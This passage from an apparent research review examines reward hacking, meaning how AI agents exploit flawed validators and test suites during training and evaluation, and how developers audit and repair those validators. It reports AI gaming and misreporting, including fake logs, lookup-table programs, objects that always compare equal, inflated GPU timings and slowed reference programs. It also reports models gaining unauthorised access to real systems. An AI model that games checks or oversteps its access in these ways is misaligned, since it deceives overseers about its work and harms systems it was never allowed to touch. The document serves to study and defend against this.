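The conditions made exploits easy to find, though, because Ray had planted the bugs, and in the fuzzing runs the faulty tool-call validator accepted about 87 percent of the wrong calls. If the template pool had a similar share of exploits, two random draws would include at least one 98 percent of the time, which is what Ray observed. So the search probably needed few queries because the pool contained so many exploits. If only one response in 10,000 triggered a flaw, a random search would need about 30,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

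Fuzzing is useful for choosing repairs. In one of Ray's comparisons, the faulty mathematics validator accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and then tightening the numerical comparison eliminated the remaining 28.

However, a clean fuzzing result doesn't always show that a validator works. Ray ran 80 wrong tool calls through jsonschema, an existing open-source validator, and it accepted none of them. But it couldn't parse any of them, so it would presumably have rejected correct calls in the same format too. A developer can guard against this by adding correct responses to the test set and checking that the validator accepts them.

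All such tests depend on someone thinking of the exploit. *Gaia2* acknowledges that its tests on altered copies of correct solutions "only catch anticipated behaviors". In its example of the code exploit that training exposed, the agent had to find the contact who appeared in the most calendar events. It replied with long, convoluted template code full of conditions and never named anyone.

The paper does not say whether the tests on altered solutions were run before training exposed the flaw, so it is unclear whether those tests missed it. The developers also compared the validator with human labels on 450 attempts and found 98 percent agreement. Those attempts came from models running the benchmark, not from policies trained against the validator, so even near-perfect agreement is weak evidence that training could not exploit the validator.

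Huang and colleagues based their tests on the single symbols and the gibberish they had seen during training. They tried 13 types of attack on 471 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of attacks that made each model accept a wrong answer.

| Model used as second checker | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 23.6% | 20.8% | No |
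| Same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | No |

The attacks correctly showed that both versions of the small model had exploits, but a developer could not have predicted from the attack results which version a policy would exploit. Fine-tuning had even halved how often gibberish succeeded, yet gibberish was one of the two exploits the policy went on to use. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. Chance is another possible explanation, since the success rates are not very different and the study does not report repeated runs.

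xVerify, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, held up better in training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. Its resistance to known attacks predicted its resistance in training, whereas accuracy on ordinary answers had given the wrong prediction for the fine-tuned model. But this evidence comes from one model on one dataset.

### Predicting which exploit a run will find

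A test that takes little compute can predict more if it measures how a validator ranks responses as well as whether it makes mistakes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. A program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. A language model then explains the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision.

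The true reward is high when an explanation names the features that matter and no others. Suppose only the tool and the role matter in a case. An explanation that names just those two gets 1. One that names all ten features gets 0.33, because only two of the ten are relevant.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the validator in seven ways and audited each version before training. They wrote test explanations of known quality, including some padded with irrelevant features, and calculated two measures.

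- Selection error is the chance that the validator prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. A tie counts as half an error.
- Gap sign is the sign of the average of V − T, the validator reward minus the true reward. A validator with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

A validator that checks only whether the explanation states the right decision has a selection error of 0.504. Good and bad explanations usually both state it, so most pairs tie. The "sufficiency" validator tests whether the named features are enough to fix the decision. Naming all ten features is always enough, so this validator overrates padded explanations. The "recall-only" validator also ignores irrelevant features. Another version makes random mistakes about which features an explanation names.

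The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true reward before this training was 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, they come from two seeds.

| Validator | Selection error | Final true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Better explanations |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
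| Random mistakes, 15% per feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Worse explanations, no padding |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | Reward reached its maximum and learning stopped |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |

The recall-only validator and the one with random mistakes have almost the same selection error, but they failed differently. The recall-only validator is optimistic, so the policy had an exploit to learn, and the number of features named per explanation rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Random mistakes made the other validator pessimistic on average, so it undervalued good work but didn't reward any one exploit.

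The average size of a validator's errors predicted the results of longer optimisation less well. One version used an outdated set of rules for explanations and scored them more than 0.3 too low, but its policies finished at 0.875 and 0.840, about as well as those trained on the exact reward. GRPO-style training compares responses within a group, so a validator that scores every response too low but ranks them correctly does little damage.

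At the start of training, the language-model judge gave 0.884 when the true reward was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to exploit it. The audit forecast otherwise, with a selection error of 0.090 and a slightly pessimistic gap. The audit was right in the single run, where the policy finished at 0.865, level with the exact reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other software, another base model and different settings, making nine configurations including the original. The same kinds of failure recurred, and every policy trained on the sufficiency validator named more features than before. Only two of the eight new configurations included every validator, so the evidence is weaker than nine full tests would provide. The audit also can't predict by itself that learning will stop. That requires a short pilot run to measure how often all the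 responses in a group earn the same reward. The audit could detect the weakness to padding because someone had thought to include padded explanations.

A sampling test can also predict which tasks will show exploits. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of short programming problems with about three tests each. A related project provides about 105 extra tests per problem. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model. A problem's leakiness is the share of its programs that fail the extra tests, counting only programs that pass the original ones.

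Zhang then trained the model against the original tests. Zhang had preregistered the main analyses, meaning fixed them in writing before collecting the data. Leakiness predicted where false positives earned reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 216 problems. On problems with some measured leakiness, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the others. For two other model families, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

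The test can miss leaks on hard problems. In each of the three families, there was one problem with a measured leakiness of zero where more than half of the rewarded programs were false positives. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these problems only one to four times in 16, too few to rule out a leak. Developers should record problems with so few passes as unmeasured and draw more samples for them. The method also needs a second, stricter test suite, which many developers won't have.

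### Predicting how much harm it will do

The size of the harm has been much harder to forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple rule to their first set of runs:

harm ≈ b × s × u.

The rule estimates harm as b × s × u. Harm is the final true reward under the exact validator minus the final true reward under the degraded one. Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps on which the responses in a group earned different rewards, which gave the policy something to learn from. The constant b was 1.81 for optimistic validators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With a selection error of 0.2 and differing rewards on 60 percent of steps, the rule gives a harm of 0.22 for an optimistic validator and 0.09 for a pessimistic one.

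The rule fitted well, but the researchers derived it after the runs had finished. In the replication, the constants were 0.565 and 0.175, so the same example would give only 0.07 and 0.02. Optimistic validators still did more harm for a given amount of ranking error, but how much more was very uncertain. The harm from the sufficiency validator was 0.218 in the first set of runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones.

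Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including how many weights they trained, the model's numerical precision and the amount of training, but none accounted for it. They did correctly predict that one model would be harmed more if it started with better explanations. When they raised its starting reward from 0.672 to 0.764, the harm grew from 0.017 to 0.087. A pilot can therefore understate the harm if its policy is still poor at the task.

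Zhang found very little harm, even though the test had correctly located the false positives. Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than policies trained on the extra tests, but on problems kept out of training, their pass rates differed by only 0.2 points, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives rose only from 14.5 to 15.2 percent over 400 steps, and did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. A full review found real bugs in only about 48 percent of these false positives. Many of the others came from faults in the extra tests, disputed conventions or time limits.

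This contrasts with Egashira and colleagues' planted faults, where the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. One reason is that every program that passes gets the same reward, right or wrong, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong ones when a group contains both. In Zhang's runs, the accepted programs were all false positives in only 12 to 14 percent of the groups that had any.

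How quickly a false positive spreads during training probably also depends on its kind. On the problem where bugs persisted most, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same sorts of mistake. A bug in one short program seldom helps with another problem, whereas padding or an answer of "{" can earn reward on any problem, and each success makes the exploit more likely on every other task. So when a quick test turns up a false positive, a developer can try the same behaviour on unrelated tasks. If it works there too, it is a better candidate for rapid growth than a bug that passes one weak test. No study here has tested this as a forecasting rule, and Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so natural false positives may behave differently in larger models or longer runs.

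Until such forecasts improve, the developer has to measure harm during the long run itself. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the first and last checkpoints with the training validator and with a panel of validators that the policy never trained against. They then calculate

(change in the panel's score) / (change in validator reward).

A ratio of 1 means the panel confirms the whole gain, 0 means it confirms none, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse while its reward rose. In the five-seed runs from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the validator's acceptance rate rose by 29.9 points and correctness fell by 28.3, so the ratio would be about −0.95 if true correctness were used in place of the panel.

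Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can hide a decline that has already begun. On the best-of-n curve fitted by Gao and colleagues, the total gain stays positive until the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. A developer who also compares each checkpoint with the one before would see a negative ratio soon after the peak. But changes between neighbouring checkpoints are small, and Wan and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unstable when validator reward changes little. They therefore recommend reporting both changes along with the ratio.

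## What weaker models predict about stronger ones

Developers often reuse a validator for stronger models, including some that did not exist when they tested it. Attacks by today's models are useful evidence only if they resemble what those stronger models will do. A model's attacks depend on which exploits it can carry out and whether it tries them, and many published exploit rates do not separate the two.

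### Ability and inclination

A model's ability to exploit a validator is how often it succeeds when a prompt tells it to cheat. Its inclination is how often it cheats when the prompt only tells it to do the task. Models with similar ability can differ widely in inclination. In EleutherAI's tests, for example, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS was far more inclined to use them.

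A low inclination is less reassuring when the validator is for training, because training reinforces any exploit the policy happens to try.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the inclination to cheat in 13 models from four companies. The agents cleaned data, searched logs, sped up programs and reconstructed files, and the prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. Each workspace contained possible shortcuts. For example, a folder beside one large log held the answers the agent was supposed to extract from it. One program checked the agents' results against hidden data, and another searched the records of their actions for exploits.

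The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. They succeeded at similar rates (77.8 and 81.2 percent), so general ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Thaman still calls the result an association, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

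The paper's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored results per model, so V3's rate is based on only one or two exploits. The breakdown by task type is hard to believe. With about 70 results per type, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4 percent, yet the paper lists rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for V3 on all four types. The overall difference between the two models is more reliable, because their confidence intervals are far apart.

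Models were also more inclined to exploit harder tasks. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same exploits, raising the median number of tool calls for an honest success from 12 to 23. All 13 models exploited the harder versions more often, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 going from 0 to 1.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0 to 1.2 percent. These two small increases could be due to chance, since a model with no exploits in 275 results could still have a true rate of about 1 percent.

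Even such a low rate could matter in training. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded uses per step, or 0.75 percent of the 256 responses in each step. A model that exploited a validator at that rate would produce 275 clean results about one time in eight. The threshold comes from a different model and task, so it is only a rough guide.

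In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) seem to find that stronger models exploited tests less than weaker ones did. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests combined the features. For example, in a database task, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. The researchers call the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates the "reward hacking gap".

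That gap includes honest failures. An agent can do its best and still build a database that can join and group, but not in the same query. At the other extreme, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs in a table. Stronger models can build more of the real system, which narrows the gap, but a narrower gap is weak evidence of how well they could cheat if they tried.

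Both studies found worse results on tasks that required more work. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. A stronger model may have less reason to cheat on a fixed set of tasks because it can do more of them properly. So to measure its inclination to cheat, a developer should include tasks that are difficult for that model.

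In a third study, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on a flawed validator, which rewarded them for passing an incomplete test suite on programming-contest problems. The suite had three known exploits: an object that compares as equal to anything, an early exit, and a configuration file that changes how the tests run. They counted an attempt as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite and below 0.1 on a complete one. At the end of training, the exploit rate was 8 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent for one with 7 billion and 65 percent for one with 14 billion.

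The researchers describe this as threshold-like, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. The smallest model may also have sampled the exploits too rarely to learn them. Lyu and colleagues' model, which was the same size, began to exploit its judges only after they fine-tuned it to produce exploit patterns more often.

Beigi and colleagues also measured whether a model could recognise an exploit. They gave the model finished exploits and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it would pass. The recognition score is the share of exploits for which the model gave good answers to all three questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of the models compared, 82 percent, but exploited the test suite in only 48 percent of attempts.

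Another experiment separates ability from inclination more clearly. The researchers took a policy that exploited the flawed suite in 40 percent of attempts and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps. Its exploit rate fell to 3 percent, but its recognition score stayed at about 73 percent. When they brought back the flawed suite, exploitation reached 25 percent within 22 steps, while a new policy took 164. Training could reinforce the remaining 3 percent, so recognition may not fully explain why exploitation returned so quickly. Even so, the result suggests that a policy's good behaviour under a sound validator may not last long if the validator is replaced with a flawed one.

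Recognition scores also predicted exploitation before it became common. Among saved versions of the policy that exploited the suite in under 5 percent of attempts, those with high recognition scores were, 20 steps later, exploiting it in an average of 37 percent of attempts, compared with 5 percent for those with low scores. The evidence comes from one environment with three known flaws. The questions also show the model a finished exploit, which is easier to recognise than to invent.

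### Repairing validators with a weak attacker

Zeng and colleagues tested whether repairs based on a weak model's attacks can protect a validator from stronger models. On Terminal-Bench, the weak model was GPT-5.6-Luna, which attacked and repaired each task's validator in a loop.

1. **Isolate the validator.** The agent works in one container, and the validator runs in a new one. Only the files on a list pass between them. A program writes the first version of the list by running the reference solution and noting which files it changes.
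2. **Attack.** Luna reads the validator's source code and has three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. A language-model judge checks whether a successful attempt was an exploit.
3. **Repair.** Luna, in a separate role, changes the validator, the agent's environment or the list of files to stop the exploit.
4. **Check the repair.** A reviewer model rejects changes that weaken the tests or alter the task. Recorded honest solutions must still pass, and a new solver that has not seen the validator's code must complete the task. If a repair fails, Luna gets the reasons and tries again.
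5. **Attack the repaired version.** The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. It normally stops sooner if Luna's three attacks all fail after at least one successful repair.

The researchers then tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three stronger models that had played no part in the loop. Each model made three attempts per task under each of several conditions. It either did the task honestly or tried to cheat with no hints, with descriptions of eight published exploits, or with the validator's source code.

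The table gives the percentage of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Validator | Honest work | Attack, no hints | Attack, published exploits | Attack, source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Isolated, no repairs | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Isolated and repaired | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Isolation alone cut attacks without hints from 69.9 to 30.1 percent, which is most of the total fall. Luna's repairs account only for the further fall to 12.1 percent. Thaman also found that simple precautions, including less access to files and stricter scoring, cut exploit rates from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with almost no loss of honest success.

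In a separate test, repairs alone reduced the success rate of attacks without hints to 33.3 percent, about as much as isolation alone did. But against an attacker that could read the source, either measure alone left more than 92 percent of attacks successful, while both together left 63.1 percent. This is probably because an agent that shares a container with the tests can bypass a good repair by replacing the software that runs it.

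The remaining successes were concentrated in certain tasks. If every task had the same 63.1 percent success rate, Opus 5 would have broken about 95 percent of the validators with three attempts at each. It broke 73 of 102 (71.6 percent), and nearly nine out of ten attempts on those succeeded. It failed all three attempts on each of the other 29. The average therefore combines validators that the repairs barely protected with some that may now be hard to exploit.

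Three failed attempts are weak evidence that any one task is secure, though. Across all the benchmarks in the study, Opus 5 originally exploited 295 tasks without hints. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. If an exploit works in one attempt out of five, three attempts will all fail about half the time, so the number of secure tasks is probably below 201.

### What made the repairs effective

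Zeng and colleagues repeated the Terminal-Bench experiment with parts of the method changed. The figures are again percentages of Opus 5's attempts.

| Version of the method | Honest work | Attack, no hints | Attack, source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Luna cannot read the source | 93.8 | 25.8 | 91.2 |
| Repairs cannot change the file list | 93.8 | 24.2 | 86.6 |
| No isolation | 91.2 | 33.3 | 92.8 |
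| Single repair, checked | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| Single repair, unchecked | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |
| Repeated repairs, unchecked | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

Letting Luna read the source made a large difference. When Luna could not read it, attacks by Opus 5 that used the source succeeded 91.2 percent of the time, barely less than with isolation alone. Information can partly make up for a lack of ability. On the original validators, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23.2 percent of attacks without the source and 83.3 percent with it. Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9 percent with neither the source nor any hints.

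The single-repair versions test whether it helps to attack each repaired validator again. Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated validator and then made one repair. The unchecked version stopped more attacks but also rejected many honest solutions, so the checked version is the fairer comparison. The full loop's advantage over the checked version is about 20 points (63.1 percent compared with 83.3).

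Some of the advantage may come from extra computation. Model calls cost about $153 for the full loop and about $25 for the single-repair experiment. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the cause harder to identify. The Astropy task described earlier shows how repeated attacks can help.

Further rounds brought smaller gains. The success rate of source-reading attacks fell from 96.1 to 76.8 percent after two rounds, then to 72.9 after five, 67.0 after ten and 63.1 after 15. Without hints, the rate had already fallen to 13.1 percent after five rounds. Running the same weak attacker for longer therefore seems unlikely to close most of the remaining gaps.

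The unchecked loop had the lowest attack success rates, but it also rejected many honest solutions, so an attack success rate means little without the honest pass rate.

### KernelBench and SETA

KernelBench asks agents to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs) that give correct results faster than a reference program. The validator has to run the agent's code to time it, so a separate container does not fully isolate the two. Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the timing into an outside process as well. GPT-5.6-Terra made the attacks and repairs on 53 tasks, with shared notes so that discoveries on one task could help on others. Luna did this work for 155 tasks on SETA.

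Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successful attacks on the original validator, after isolation and after the repairs.

| Benchmark | Attacker | No hints | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 |
| KernelBench | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 0 → 0 | 95.6 → 96.9 → 62.9 |
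| KernelBench | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 3.1 → 0 | 98.1 → 92.5 → 81.1 |
| KernelBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 → 1.3 → 1.9 | 64.2 → 74.2 → 44.0 |
| SETA | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0 → 46.9 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 86.5 → 66.2 |
| SETA | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 → 62.8 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 95.1 → 74.2 |
| SETA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 → 63.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 86.7 → 71.8 |

In every row, repairs lowered the success rate of attackers who read the source, but it still ranged from 40 to 81 percent. On KernelBench, successful attacks without the source had almost disappeared before the first repair. A developer who tested only without the source would have thought the isolated validators nearly secure, but attackers who read it beat them in at least 74 percent of attempts.

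The repairs also worked against models from other companies. Luna and Terra belong to the same series as Sol, so they might have found the exploits Sol favours and missed those of Opus 5 or Gemini. Compared with isolation alone, the repairs lowered source-reading success most for Sol on Terminal-Bench and KernelBench, but on SETA the drop was about as large for Opus 5. The repairs also affected honest work more on SETA, where Gemini's honest success rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent.

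A developer can infer little from a weak attacker's failure to find an exploit, as two tasks show. In one, from KernelBench, the agent had to average the values in a large array. One of Terra's attacks returned correct results when the validator checked them and zeros when it measured speed. After a repair, Terra computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because every timed run had the same input. The next repair changed the input for each run, and the loop stopped after Terra failed three times. But Opus 5 found another exploit. It did the calculation on the CPU while giving the GPU trivial work, so the GPU timer recorded a huge improvement.

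In a SETA task, the agent had to fix a program that shuts down worker processes and forcibly stops any that do not respond. Luna faked the log entries, rewrote the unresponsive worker so it would stop when asked, and ran impostor processes. After four repairs to the validator, Luna failed three times and the loop stopped. Opus 5 then also failed three times, although it had succeeded in all three attempts before the repairs.

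### The earlier loop

Zhong and colleagues built an earlier version of the loop with Gemini 3 Flash as the weak model. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints from 39.2 to 16.7 percent. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell only from 50 to 39 percent, and the rate of honest success fell from 76.1 to 65.2 percent.

On KernelBench, attacks without hints fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. But these attackers could not read the source. The researchers also collected the attacks once and replayed the same programs against every version of the validator, so no attacker could adapt to the repairs. In the later study, new attackers without the source also failed almost every time, so access to the source is probably the main reason that study still found so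 many successful attacks.

The zero also depended on a correction made after the loop. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues had checked the KernelBench repairs with only a reference solution, which did not use the standard method of submitting custom GPU code. The final validator blocked that method and rejected every honest attempt in the evaluation. After they had a model relax two of the defences, 98 percent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 percent of Opus 4.7's passed, and the recorded attacks still failed.

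One exploit shows why the source code helped the weak model. KernelBench calculates a program's speed-up as the reference program's running time divided by the agent's. Gemini 3 Flash noticed that slowing the reference down would raise this score, and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. It found this kind of exploit twice with the source, while none of 49 attempts without the source did. Based on those 49 failures alone, the chance of finding it without the source could still be as high as 6 percent per attempt.

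### Fewer attacks do not measure overlap

The attack rates in these experiments measure the effect of repairs, so they do not show that weak and strong models find mostly the same exploits.

Suppose a validator has five exploits, and the developer repairs the four that a weak attacker finds. A strong attacker that can use all five will still succeed every time with the fifth, even though the weak attacker found 80 percent of them. The opposite can happen too. In SETA task 1219, a weak attacker might find only the fake query program, and the developer might respond with a test that takes a real screenshot. If that test also stops the hollow packages and the dummy process, a strong attacker that relied on these three exploits will fail, even though the weak attacker found only one of them.

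The choice of tasks limits the inference further. Luna could both solve and exploit all 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, so the results cannot show how often a strong model would exploit a validator when a weak one had found nothing. That rate is what a developer most wants to know after a search finds no exploits.

To measure overlap, researchers would need to run both attackers on the same unrepaired validator, with the same access, prompt and number of attempts. They could then group the successful attacks by the repairs that stop them and calculate the share of the strong attacker's exploits that the weak one also found.

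This share needs a baseline, because two batches of attacks by the same weak model will not match perfectly either. If the two batches share 60 percent of their exploits, a 55 percent overlap with the strong attacker is little evidence of a difference in ability. *Terminal Wrench*, the public collection of attack records, has attacks by several models on the same tasks, but all the models were strong.

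Replaying the strong model's original attacks against the repaired validator would also help. If most still work, the repairs did not cover its exploits. If most fail but its new attacks succeed, the model has found other exploits that the repairs either missed or created.

Zeng and colleagues used three attackers, each from a different company, which is too few to predict how attack success grows with the gap in ability. On the repaired Terminal-Bench validators, Sol succeeded at 92.5 percent of honest attempts and 49.3 percent of source-reading attacks. Opus 5 succeeded at slightly fewer honest attempts, 91.2 percent, but many more attacks, 63.1 percent. Honest performance is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's strength. A better experiment would use several sizes or generations of one model family. Researchers could make the repairs with the weakest model, fit a curve to the attack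 success rates of all but the strongest, and check whether the curve predicts the strongest model's rate.

Searchers find more distinct exploits together when their errors differ, which mattered for choosing recipes. But to predict a future policy's exploits, at least some searchers should resemble that policy. Zhong and colleagues similarly argue that a loop protects best against models of the same generation as its attacker, and that developers should update the attacker periodically.

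### Known exploits, new searches and a held-out searcher

A developer can keep every confirmed exploit in a fixed suite and rerun it after each change to the validator. The suite should also include honest solutions, to catch repairs that make the validator reject good work. Its main advantage is that the attacks stay identical, so any change in the result must come from the validator. In the corrected version of the earlier KernelBench loop, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recorded attacks without hints succeeded 76 percent of the time before the repairs and 2 percent after two rounds, but 61 percent after five. By the eighth round, none succeeded. A developer who stopped rerunning the attacks after the second round would have missed the setback.

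A good score on a fixed suite is weak evidence that a validator will resist new exploits. After isolation, Sol's attacks on Terminal-Bench succeeded 3.9 percent of the time with the eight published exploits as hints, 19.9 percent with no hints and 89.9 percent with the source. The hints may have distracted Sol with methods that no longer worked.

Each repair therefore calls for a new search with access to the repaired source. Training can also quickly shift a policy to whatever exploit is left. When Beigi and colleagues blocked two of three known exploits, policies that had already learned to cheat were, within 60 steps, using the remaining one in 49 to 61 percent of attempts.

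The final test needs a held-out model to search for exploits, preferably one that is stronger than the earlier searchers and from a different company. The developer should test whether this model can cheat by telling it to and letting it read the validator's source code, and test whether it tends to cheat by giving it only the ordinary task. Once the developer fixes an exploit the model found, the model is no longer held out, so the next final test needs a different one.

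Cost need not stop benchmark developers from doing this. Recorded model calls for the full loop cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, $1.65 per SETA task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some judging and review. Some flaws cannot be fixed at this level. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. The developer has to redesign or drop such a task.

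Terminal-Bench already uses deliberate attackers. According to Zhong and colleagues, the team behind version 2.0 ran an exploit agent once during its audit of the tasks and had people review the attempts. The audit of five benchmarks described earlier still found exploits in version 2.0. Zhong and colleagues counted 13 exploitable tasks out of 89, while Zeng and colleagues counted 47, although both reported the same total of 3,632 attack records, so a count needs a clear definition. Zeng and colleagues also say that the official Terminal-Bench repository has adopted an earlier version of their loop for auditing exploits.

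Anthropic has had to revise its tests of inclination. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. In a later assessment, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

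A general safety test may not reveal such a tendency. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic studied a deliberately misaligned model that was more prone than production models to escape its test environment and attack infrastructure, but could look largely normal on broad safety evaluations. Anthropic said it had not confirmed reward hacking as a cause of the real incidents.
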